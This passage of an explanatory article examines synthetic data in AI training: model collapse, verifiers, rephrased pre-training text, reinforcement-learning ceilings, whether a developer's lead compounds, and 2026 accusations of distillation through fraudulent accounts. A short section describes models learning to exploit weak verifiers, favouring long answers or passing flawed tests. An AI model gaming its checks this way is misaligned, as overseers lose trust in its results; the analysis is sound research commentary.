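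In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles. Performance then fell only slightly.

### Keeping the real data

Developers normally keep their old data when they generate more. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared keeping old data with replacing it, using small language models and a set of simple children's stories. Each new model trained either on only the previous model's stories or on the original stories plus those written by all earlier models.

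They measured each model's loss, or prediction error, on stories it had not seen. The smallest model, with 9 million parameters, started with a loss of 1.82. By the fourth generation, its loss rose to 2.39 when new stories replaced the old ones but fell to 1.74 when the stories accumulated. The largest model, with 126 million parameters, started at 1.71 and reached 2.23 with replacement and 1.59 with accumulation. The amount of data alone doesn't explain the difference, because the smallest model's loss still rose to 2.18 when it trained on a growing set of purely synthetic stories.

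Gerstgrasser and colleagues also analyzed linear regression, where the error can be calculated exactly. The table gives the error relative to that of the first model, which trained only on real data.

| Data for each new model | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic data only | 10 | 100 |
| Newest synthetic data only, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data plus all synthetic data so far | 1.55 | 1.63 |

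When data accumulates, round *i* supplies only 1/*i* of the total, so its noise adds 1/*i*<sup>2</sup> to the squared error. The sum starts at 1 and grows with each round, but never exceeds π<sup>2</sup>/6, or about 1.64. In this mathematical model, keeping the real data limits the damage from synthetic data, but no later model is better than the first. The language models did improve slightly, perhaps because the later ones also trained for more steps.

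Researchers still disagree about how far accumulation helps. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a dispute over whether accumulation prevents collapse or only delays it, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that the final model can be worse than one trained on real data alone. Some of the disagreement is about definitions, since Gerstgrasser and colleagues count it as collapse only if the error keeps growing, and a model can avoid that but still be worse than it would have been without synthetic data. A survey, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability.

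### Adding information with a verifier

A student model can outperform its teacher only if training adds something the teacher's raw output lacks. A verifier does this by identifying which outputs are good. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) measured how much difference this makes.

The first task was to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, a standard algebra problem that ordinary software solves correctly. After training on 200,000 examples, the model was right to within 1% on 20% of new problems. It could often produce a good answer without being able to pick it out. At least one of its 50 most likely answers was right for 60% of problems, but the answer it rated most likely was right for only 19%.

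Feng and colleagues then trained new models on the first model's answers. Even 10 million unfiltered answers, 50 times the original training set, produced a model worse than the first. Filtering the answers with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. Even a verifier that accepted every right answer and about half of the wrong ones helped, producing a model roughly as good as the first.

They also proved a rule for a simpler case, in which each answer is one of two classes and the amount of data is unlimited. Suppose the generator is wrong with probability *p*, and the verifier keeps a fraction φ of right answers and ψ of wrong ones. Training succeeds if

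*p* < 1 ÷ (1 + ψ/φ)

and fails completely if *p* is above that value. This is the same as requiring that most of the answers the verifier keeps are right. If the generator is wrong 80% of the time and the verifier keeps every right answer, for example, it must reject at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. Real tasks don't have such a sharp threshold, and the eigenvalue model could tolerate a less accurate verifier than this.

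The second task was to summarise news articles, which has no single right answer. Feng and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 on about 38,000 articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarise all 307,000 articles in the collection. They tried several ways of selecting the best of its summaries for further training:

- Choosing the 12.5% closest to the human-written summaries gave a better model than training on all the human-written summaries.
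- Choosing the ones that Llama 2 itself found most likely gave a modest improvement.
- Choosing the ones that the newer Llama 3 found most likely worked about as well as choosing at random, although Llama 3 writes better summaries than Llama 2.

A stronger model is therefore not always a better verifier. The best method also needed a human-written summary of every article, which a developer usually won't have for the tasks where it wants synthetic data.

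### What happens after many rounds?

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the cycle of generating, filtering and retraining many times. They started with a model that draws handwritten digits, trained on only 500 real images. A second model, trained to tell real digits from generated ones, served as the verifier and kept the best 10% of each batch.

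With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the drawings improved quickly and then levelled off. After 40 rounds, the model scored 21.2 on a standard measure of how far images differ from real ones, where lower is better. A model trained directly on all 60,000 images scored 17.6. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the drawings stopped improving sooner, and with the weakest verifier they got worse. A small language model that summarised news also improved early and then levelled off over 15 rounds. Without filtering, its score hardly changed.

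The plateau has a mathematical explanation, at least for linear regression. Each round of filtering moves the model a fixed fraction of the way towards the answer the verifier's judgements are centred on, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center". Generating more samples reduces the random error but doesn't change where the model ends up. If the verifier is biased, the model eventually takes on the same bias, and early gains can reverse.

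A good verifier therefore both prevents collapse and gives the generator information it lacks. The digit model improved because the verifier's decisions to accept or reject drawings passed on information from 60,000 real images. Once the model had learned what it could from the verifier, more compute brought little further gain.

### Rewritten text in pre-training

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), the largest controlled study of synthetic data in pre-training. They had a 7-billion-parameter model rephrase web pages, as clear prose or as questions and answers, and write new textbook chapters from keywords. They then mixed this material with ordinary web text.

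| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| One-third rephrased, two-thirds web | Same loss with a fifth to a tenth of the training, at larger data budgets |
| Rephrased text only | No faster |
| One-third textbook, two-thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Textbook chapters only | Notably worse |

Training worked best when about 30% of the text was rephrased. The comparison used unfiltered web text, so a leading developer would see a smaller gain. Filtering alone can give as large a gain. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026), an opinion article on the AI platform Hugging Face, cites a result in which training on 38 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection, matched the performance of training on 300 billion ordinary tokens. A developer that already filters its data well can't assume that rephrasing will make training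 another five to ten times more efficient.

Better teacher models didn't reliably produce better rephrased text. Kang and colleagues compared Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters as teachers. The 8-billion model produced better data than the smallest one, but the 70-billion model gave no further improvement, and its clear-prose versions were consistently less useful. Tramel, an Nvidia researcher who works on synthetic data, presented figures from another project, BeyondWeb, in the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026). In that project, even a 3-billion-parameter teacher did as well as an 8-billion one, and the teacher with the lowest benchmark scores wrote the best data. Tramel attributes this to reformatting text being much easier than reasoning.

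Rephrasing saves compute even after counting the compute used to generate the text. Training on 23.2 billion tokens of BeyondWeb's data gave the same accuracy as training on 180 billion tokens of ordinary web data. Tramel calculates that generating the data and training on it together took 17% as much compute as training on the web data when an 8-billion-parameter model generated the text, and 14% when a 3-billion-parameter model did.

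The returns from synthetic data flatten as the amount grows, especially when all of it has the same form. In BeyondWeb, models trained on a single style of rewriting stopped improving early, while those trained on a mixture of styles kept improving. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) found that gains from synthetic mathematics text levelled off near 300 billion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model reached its best result at about 1 trillion tokens, while a 3-billion-parameter model needed 4 trillion. If that pattern holds for larger models, they will stop improving on a given kind of synthetic data after fewer tokens.

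All these students are tiny by the standards of the leading developers. Kang and colleagues found that their larger models tolerated synthetic data somewhat less well, but they mostly measured loss, not performance on useful tasks. The Hugging Face article describes a much larger model, with 400 billion parameters, from the American company Arcee AI. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens, nearly half of them synthetic, and matched similar models on standard tests. So a large model can use trillions of synthetic tokens without obvious harm, but we don't know how much they helped, because there was no version without them.

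Some synthetic data may be worth more than its immediate effect suggests, because adding it early can make later training more productive. Tramel describes an experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter model's pre-training included 20% reasoning data (worked problems in mathematics, code and science). After pre-training, the model scored 50% on coding, compared with 41% without that data. After reinforcement learning, the scores on a harder coding test were 32% with the data and 13% without it.

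### How much progress has come from data?

Better data has been a large source of progress even without synthetic text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in public datasets with improvements in model design. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

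Replacing 2019 training data with 2025 data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12. Changing the model recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced compute about 44-fold. Over six years, this averages roughly 1.5-fold a year from data and 1.25-fold a year from the model recipe.

These results come from very small models. The largest runs used 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, a ten-millionth of the 10<sup>26</sup> that the biggest runs have probably passed. Patel and Han think data quality may matter less for large models, because they have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. They add that many advances in model design, such as ways of keeping training stable, matter mainly because they make very large runs possible. An experiment with small models captures little of their benefit.

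The gains from data came largely from collecting more of the web and filtering it better. The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that users had linked to on Reddit. The 2025 dataset drew on the whole web and used a trained model to predict which pages would be most useful. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data, so the factor of 12 doesn't directly measure its value. But if developers run out of web text to filter, they would need synthetic data to sustain the gains from data, which have been the larger source of progress at this scale.

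### Does reinforcement learning have a ceiling?

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts, so the way performance grows with compute shows what more model-made data is worth. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring this. Most of their experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others. The share of problems it solved followed an S-shaped curve:

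*R* = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) ÷ (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub> ÷ *C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

Here *R*<sub>0</sub> is the success rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C* is the compute used so far and *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the amount that gives half the possible gain. *B* sets how steep the curve is. It was about 2 for their best method, so using three times *C*<sub>mid</sub> gives 90% of the possible gain and ten times gives 99%.

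Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and the second half followed it closely. For their best method in the main comparison, the curve's ceiling was a success rate of about 61%.

The ceiling depends on the method and the model. In an earlier version of the method, using higher numerical precision for one part of the calculation raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer attempts slowed its progress at first but led to a higher ceiling, as did larger batches of problems. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, surpassed the small model's final result using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Many other choices changed only how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

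The curve is also based on a fixed set of problems, which the model works through repeatedly. A developer that keeps producing harder problems might raise the ceiling, but these experiments didn't test that.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that most training runs stop well before performance plateaus. One of them, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), finds that the plateau usually appears only beyond the compute budgets of most runs. Before then, a simpler rule fits well, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The rule's predictions were highly reliable for mathematics up to twice the compute used to fit the curve, but less so for coding and planning.

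*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also found that most of its runs stayed on the rising part of the curve. A model's loss after pre-training strongly predicted its performance after reinforcement learning, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99. In the smallest models, with 20 million parameters, it also predicted the ceiling. Reinforcement learning thus seems to depend heavily on what the model learned in pre-training, and better pre-training makes further reinforcement learning worthwhile.

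### Tasks with and without a reliable check

Code and mathematics suit this kind of training because the checks are easy to run and nearly unbiased. In Yi and colleagues' terms, a proof checker's knowledge center is the truth, so repeated training leads towards correct proofs. A test suite is less reliable, since a wrong program can pass every test, but a developer can add tests. Both kinds of check also work on problems that no person has solved, so the model can go beyond its human examples.

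For an essay or a business plan, the verifier is usually another model that scores answers against a list of criteria. It may score long answers too highly or miss a factual error, and training then rewards those faults. Generating more answers doesn't help, because the model also gets better at finding ones that the verifier wrongly accepts.

Such training can still work. In the *Autodata* experiments, a small student model gained far more in legal reasoning, where another model judged the answers, than in mathematics and physics. So checkable subjects don't show larger gains in every experiment. But the judge was far more capable than the student, which could gain a lot just by moving towards the judge's standards. A leading developer training its best model has no stronger model to use as a judge, so the legal result gives little indication of how far that model could improve.

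It is also uncertain how much training on problems with checkable answers improves a model's other work. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and code together and found that its performance in both improved along predictable curves, but both subjects have reliable checks. In their main runs, which used only mathematics problems, the models also improved on a separate mathematics competition, which shows transfer to new problems within a subject. Transfer to law or writing would be a much stronger result and would make verified data far more valuable.

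### What extra compute buys

For rewritten web text, most of the benefit comes from the initial investment. The Hugging Face article argues that developers should spend 80% of their compute on data, based on a calculation of the break-even point. If better data makes training *m* times as efficient, a developer can spend up to 1 − 1/*m* of its original compute budget on producing the data and still break even, which is 83% for *m* = 6.

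But break-even is the most compute a developer could use without ending up worse off, not the amount that gives the best model. The article's own examples achieved their gains with much less. The whole FineWeb-Edu project took about 80,000 GPU-hours, or 1.6% of a large training run of 5 million GPU-hours. In Tramel's calculation for BeyondWeb, generating the text took between 11% and 25% of the combined compute. Using several times as much compute to generate more text in the same style would probably add little, because the gains flattened early. New styles or better source documents might add more, but they depend less on having extra chips.

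Reinforcement learning and other training on data that can be reliably checked can use much more compute. On the rising part of the curve, each doubling of compute gives about 30% of the gain from a tenfold increase, so if ten times the compute adds 10 points, each doubling adds about 3. Returns diminish steadily, but the model keeps improving until it nears its ceiling. A developer then gains more from a better pre-trained model or longer attempts than from running the same training for longer.

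Training on more generated data can make a model worse if the verifier is weak. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, a model trained on about 10,000 examples selected by a weak verifier did better than models trained on more. In that case, using compute to improve the verifier would have helped more than using it to generate examples.

Each new generation of models could renew the gains from training on model-made data, because a better pre-trained model solves problems its predecessor always failed, and a verifier can then turn those solutions into training data. How many times this can happen is still mostly a guess. Kang and colleagues tested a single round, and Yi and colleagues ran 40 rounds, but on a model that draws digits.

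## When does synthetic data make a lead compound?

Synthetic data makes a developer's lead compound only if its better model also produces better training data than its rivals' models do, and if that advantage carries over into its next model. A developer can improve its models by training them on their own output without widening its lead, because its rivals can do the same.

### Gwern's argument

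In January 2025, Gwern replied to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post about OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. The post reported that o3 at its most powerful setting cost about $3,000 per task on one reasoning test, and concluded that the first models of this kind would be too expensive to run in large numbers. Gwern argued that such a model could be worth building even if its developer never sold access to it.

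When o1 finds a correct answer for a customer after a long search, OpenAI also gets a training example that can help o3 solve similar problems more directly.

Search also makes a model temporarily stronger. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, often points out that a model that searches even briefly can match a model hundreds or thousands of times larger. If so, a developer can use search to generate training data today that would otherwise require a much larger future model.

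However, the gains from longer searches soon level off, a point Gwern based on a 2021 study of board games by Andy Jones. The developer then needs a smarter model to guide the search, so it trains one on the results so far and searches again. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered Go and chess in much this way, by playing against itself.

Gwern concluded that a developer may do best to keep its strongest model private, sell only smaller models distilled from it, and use its chips to train the next one. Gwern also expected companies with little money to fall further behind because search takes so much compute, so DeepSeek's lack of capital might hurt it more than it had in ordinary pre-training.

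Much of this was Gwern's conjecture about why OpenAI's staff had become so optimistic. Gwern thought the staff were probably wrong about how far the gains would spread beyond mathematics and coding.

The claim about successors has held up. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its researcher Sébastien Bubeck said the company had used o3 to generate training data for the new model. Forward Future, summarising an interview with OpenAI's Mark Chen, reports that the company deliberately turned to model-generated data, especially for coding. The claim about secrecy fits less well, because OpenAI released both o3 and GPT-5 and gave all of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users access to GPT-5.

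GPT-5 was a moderate improvement on o3, which generated training data for it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take people about 2 hours 17 minutes with a 50% success rate, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. OpenAI hasn't said how much of that gain came from o3's data.

None of these premises implies that one developer's lead over another will compound. If two companies have the same number of chips and one starts six months earlier, the other can follow the same path six months later. Gwern's point about DeepSeek, that unequal compute leads to unequal models, is a reason to expect a lead but not a reason to expect it to compound.

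### Did Anthropic keep a better Claude private?

Gwern's main example of a private teacher was a large Claude model that Anthropic had supposedly trained but never released. A month earlier, the SemiAnalysis report *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024) had claimed that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus and that it performed well. According to the report, Anthropic used the model to write training data and grade answers for a new version of the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of selling it. The new Sonnet was much better but cost about the same to run, so selling the larger model made little economic sense.

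Later in January, Amodei denied that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had involved any larger or more expensive model. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* treated this as a denial of the story about Opus.

Amodei's denial may not cover the model in the rumour, because Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, and the rumour was about the October version. Amodei wrote that Sonnet was trained 9 to 12 months before his essay, or roughly February to April 2024, and released 15 months after GPT-4, which gives June 2024. Both dates fit the June version, so the rumour about the October version is neither confirmed nor clearly denied.

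Even if the story is true, it describes ordinary distillation rather than a student model surpassing its teacher. It would support Gwern's view that a private model can be valuable, but it wouldn't show a lead compounding.

### Where does the feedback come from?

A commenter replying to Gwern asked how a developer would know which answers to keep. In chess or Go, the rules determine who has won. Computers can also check formal proofs and simple programs, but not a summary of a book, or even a proof written in ordinary English. The commenter suspected that OpenAI depended on people to supply hard questions with known answers. If so, training would be limited by the problems people could prepare.

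Gwern largely accepted the objection. AlphaZero can't cheat the rules of Go, but most tasks have no equally reliable judge. Even in mathematics, a proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is worth knowing. Gwern also argued against checking too strictly at the start. If only one attempt in a thousand reaches the right answer, also requiring a perfect formal proof might leave the developer with nothing to train on. The developer could instead accept any correct answer at first, then retrain with stricter standards once the model had improved.

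*OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs* suggests a way to train models on work that can't be formally checked. A model may be able to judge a result that it couldn't produce, for example by telling whether a change to a program fixes a bug. The developer can use those judgements to train another model to estimate which reasoning steps lead to good results. If larger models are also better judges, developers can use them to train models on more kinds of work.

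Patel and colleagues make a similar argument about rivals. They say a better model writes better data and is also better at filtering it. A leader with a strong model therefore benefits twice, but only on tasks where the model's judgements are accurate enough to teach it something new.

### A simple model of the gap

The following model is illustrative because its main quantities are unknown. It measures capability by effective compute, so a twofold lead means the follower would need twice as much effective compute to match the leader's model.

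Let *g* be the logarithm of the capability ratio and *c* the logarithm of the compute ratio. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so two successive doublings of a lead add the same amount to *g*. The gap in the next generation is

*g*<sub>next</sub> = *a*·*c* + *b*(1 − *s*)·*g*

The first term is the leader's gain from having more chips, and *a* is the strength of that effect. The second term is its gain from having a better teacher. *b* is the share of the teacher's lead that passes to its successor, and *s* is the share of that benefit that the follower recovers by copying.

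To simplify, write *k* for *b*(1 − *s*). If the two developers start with equally good models, the gap is *a*·*c* after one generation, *a*·*c*(1 + *k*) after two and *a*·*c*(1 + *k* + *k*<sup>2</sup>) after three. When *k* is below 1, each addition is smaller than the last, and the gap settles where one more generation leaves it unchanged:

*g* = *a*·*c* ÷ (1 − *b*(1 − *s*))

When *k* is exactly 1, every generation adds the same amount and the gap never stops growing. Above 1, the additions themselves get larger.

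Suppose the leader has twice the follower's compute and *a* is 1. Without feedback from better teachers, its lead would stay twofold. The table shows how the lead changes with different amounts of feedback.

| Generation | *b* = 0.5, *s* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.5, *s* = 0 | *b* = 0.9, *s* = 0 | *b* = 1, *s* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 8 |
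| 4 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 16 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 17.1 | 32 |
| Eventually | 2.5 | 4.0 | about 1,000 | no limit |

If half of the teacher's lead passes on, the lead settles at fourfold when the follower copies nothing, and at about 2.5-fold when the follower recovers half of the benefit by copying. If all of the teacher's lead passes on, the lead doubles with each generation when the follower copies nothing, but settles at fourfold when the follower recovers half of the benefit.

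The eventual lead rises steeply as *b* approaches 1. Raising *b* from 0.5 to 0.9 increases it from fourfold to about a thousandfold. A thousandfold lead would take many generations to develop, however, and after only two or three it would be hard to tell whether *b* was 0.9 or 1.

A value of 1 is very demanding, because a teacher with a twofold lead would have to produce data good enough to give its successor another twofold lead, on top of what the extra chips contribute. For rewritten web text, *b* is probably close to zero, since larger teachers hardly improved the data. It should be higher for difficult problems with reliable checks, because a better model can solve problems that a weaker one never does. It may also fall over time, as models learn what they can from a given verifier.

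Researchers could estimate *b* by training identical students on data from two teachers of known effective compute, then measuring the gap between the students. They would need to use the same amount of compute to generate each teacher's data, or the test would mix the effect of a better teacher with the effect of more compute.

The model can also be used to calculate whether secrecy would increase the lead. Suppose *b* is 0.5, and the follower can recover half of the benefit if the leader releases its best model but none if the leader keeps it private. Secrecy then raises the eventual lead from 2.5-fold to fourfold. But a private model earns no revenue from customers. If the lost sales reduced the leader's compute ratio from 2 to less than about 1.6, its eventual lead would be smaller than if it had released the model.

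### What if the compute ratio changes?

If *k* is below 1, a lead lasts only while the leader keeps an advantage in chips. If *k* is 0.5 and the follower matches the leader's compute, a fourfold lead shrinks to twofold in one generation and to about 1.4-fold in the next. If the follower instead gets twice as much compute as the leader, it draws level in one generation and then moves ahead.

With *k* above 1, a large enough lead can survive even when the follower has more compute. If *k* is 1.2 and the follower again has twice the leader's compute, it would need three generations to overtake a leader that starts with a fourfold lead. A leader with a 32-fold lead would just hold its position, and one that started further ahead would pull away despite having half the compute, which would be lock-in in the strict sense.

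The capability gap can also grow without limit when *k* is below 1, if the compute ratio keeps growing. Suppose the ratio starts at 2 and rises by half with each generation, while *k* is 0.5.

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| Capability ratio | 2.0 | 4.2 | 9.3 | 20.6 | 45.9 |

The capability ratio eventually grows about 2.25-fold (1.5 squared) per generation. Synthetic data multiplies the effect of buying chips faster than the rival, but the lead would stop growing soon after the compute ratio stopped growing.

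This case is closest to the position of OpenAI and Anthropic relative to smaller developers. In Epoch AI's illustration, the ratio of their compute to that of a developer whose compute grows only as fast as the world's rises by a third each year. With one model generation a year and *k* at 0.5, their capability lead would eventually grow by almost 80% a year.

The estimated ratio of OpenAI's compute to Anthropic's instead fell from about 1.8 to 1.5 in 2025. With *k* at 0.5, that would reduce OpenAI's eventual lead from about 3.2-fold to 2.25-fold, assuming the two companies use their chips equally well. So under the same assumptions about synthetic data, the leaders can pull away from everyone else while OpenAI's lead over Anthropic shrinks.

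### What economists have found about data feedback

Economists have studied a similar loop for longer, in which a company with more customers collects more data, improves its product and attracts still more customers. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model an incumbent and an entrant that compete on price over many periods. The value of each product is its basic quality plus what the company has learned from past customers, up to some maximum.

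In their basic model, a company that wins the customers in one period wins them in every later period, and more easily each time. The winner is the company that could offer the most value from now on if it kept all the customers, with later periods counting for less. An entrant with less data can therefore beat the incumbent if it learns faster or can keep learning for longer.

Suppose the two products have the same basic quality. The incumbent's learning is complete and adds 10 points to its product's value. The entrant starts with nothing and gains 3 points per period, up to 15. If each period counts for 90% as much as the one before, the entrant's learning is worth a weighted average of 11.1 points, so it wins by selling below cost at first. If each period counts for 80%, the average is only 8.1 and the incumbent wins. A patient entrant with enough money can therefore overcome a large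 head start in data.

The shape of the learning curve also matters. Hagiu and Wright consider products that don't improve until they have a minimum amount of data. A change that brings both companies closer to that minimum helps the leader, because its advantage arrives sooner. Once both are improving, a change that brings them closer to the limit of that improvement helps the company behind, because the leader has less time to benefit from its advantage.

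Boston University, where Hagiu teaches, quotes him in *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can’t* as calling the belief that data usually makes a leader unbeatable "usually wrong". His reasons in Hagiu (2024), *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, a lecture that covers language models, include that competitors can use public datasets and open-source models or buy data elsewhere. The main exception is a company with unique data about its customers.

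Neither side has much real-world evidence. ICLE, a law and economics think tank sceptical of treating data as a barrier to competition, notes that there are few empirical studies of these feedback effects.

### How self-made data differs

In Hagiu and Wright's model, a company learns only by making sales. A developer that generates its own data needs chips and a good model but not customers, so it can fall behind in the market and still improve, provided that someone pays for the compute. The tendency for the market leader to stay ahead is therefore weaker when developers generate their own data.

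Synthetic data may also have an advantage over customer data, because it can keep getting better as AI models improve. Data from a thousand more customers may mostly repeat what a company already knows, and in the economic model learning eventually stops. A better AI model can produce solutions that its predecessor never found. *b*(1 − *s*) could conceivably reach 1 this way, although a weak verifier would bring back the limit on learning.

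Rivals can also get a model's output more easily than customer records, which stay on the company's own computers. A developer that sells access to a model is selling the kind of output a rival could train on. Patel and colleagues say that data from GPT-4 was one of the main reasons so many open-source and Chinese models caught up quickly.

Copying may close less of the gap than its low cost suggests. Hagiu and Wright found that if a law might force an incumbent to share its data, an entrant competes less hard beforehand because it expects to receive the data. A follower that counts on copying the leader could similarly invest too little in its own data and verifiers, and be left with little if the leader stopped releasing its best models.

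Synthetic data can also help newcomers. PYMNTS's *Synthetic Data, Network Effects, and the Future of Competition* (2025) argues that artificial versions of large datasets could give new companies the insights in the originals without exposing personal information. This would weaken an incumbent's hold on customer data. The argument has little to do with searching for solutions to hard problems, where the advantage still comes from compute and a strong model.

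The leading developers use both kinds of data. Another reply to Gwern pointed out that a developer needs problems as well as solutions, and customers supply the problems. The developer can also learn from customers' follow-up messages whether an answer worked. A developer that kept its best model private would lose some of this feedback. Gwern doubted that OpenAI was losing much, because by default it didn't train on data from its business customers, who were probably the main users of its most expensive model.

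## Can rivals get the same data without the same compute?

Synthetic data can also help rivals catch up, because they can train on a leader's answers without paying for the failed attempts behind them.

### Searching for an answer or buying one

Suppose a rival wants correct solutions to some programming problems and has tests that show which solutions work. The leader's model solves these problems four times in five, and each attempt takes 20,000 tokens, whichever model makes it. If the rival buys solutions from the leader's model, it needs 1.25 attempts on average, or 25,000 tokens, for each correct one. If it uses its own model instead, the number of tokens depends on how often that model succeeds.

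| Rival's own success rate | Tokens to generate per correct solution | Tokens to buy instead | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 40,000 | 25,000 | 1.6× |
| 1 in 10 | 200,000 | 25,000 | 8× |
| 1 in 100 | 2 million | 25,000 | 80× |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 million | 25,000 | 800× |

The break-even price is the most the leader can charge per token, relative to the rival's cost of generating one, before buying costs the rival more than generating the data itself. Buying saves little or nothing on problems the rival's model already solves half the time, but on problems it solves one time in a hundred, the rival could pay a very large markup and still save money. Buying therefore helps most on hard problems, where having more chips also helps the leader most.

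A useful dataset can be small. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling DeepSeek's R1 takes 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so generating them takes about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, more than ten thousand times as much.

DeepSeek's student models, which started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, show how much ability such a dataset can transfer. AIME and MATH are sets of competition math problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

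| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to R1, but the smallest scored less than half as high as R1 on AIME and GPQA. A rival that copies the leader's answers therefore still needs enough compute to train and run a fairly large model.

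### The 2026 disclosures

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of extracting Claude's capabilities without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent.

MiniMax ran over 13 million of the exchanges, mostly to collect examples of coding and tool use by agents. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges covered coding, data analysis, computer use and vision. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

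DeepSeek had only about 150,000 exchanges with Claude, but it used some of them to have Claude grade answers against a rubric. That gave DeepSeek a verifier as well as data. It also had Claude write censorship-safe replies to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic also says that developers running such campaigns may want tens of thousands of new tasks for reinforcement learning, as well as finished answers.

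OpenAI made a similar complaint that month. It told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees were systematically harvesting its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

The numbers grew during the year. Lawfare reports that in a June letter to American lawmakers, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. In September, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the figures for five of them. The figures cover different periods, so daily averages are easier to compare.

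| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | more than 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | more than 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | more than 23 million | about 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | more than 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | more than 400,000 | about 20,000 |

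The Alibaba figure overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two can't be added together. DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges in those two weeks as Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

On 8 September, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had been extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI development strategy, according to Caixin Global (2026). At the end of the month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which the company first observed in early July. OpenAI blamed Moonshot (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

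China's Ministry of Commerce called the American agencies' claims groundless. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, and said that calling it an attack is a double standard. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

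Alibaba did not respond when the state-owned *Global Times* asked about the June accusation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic.

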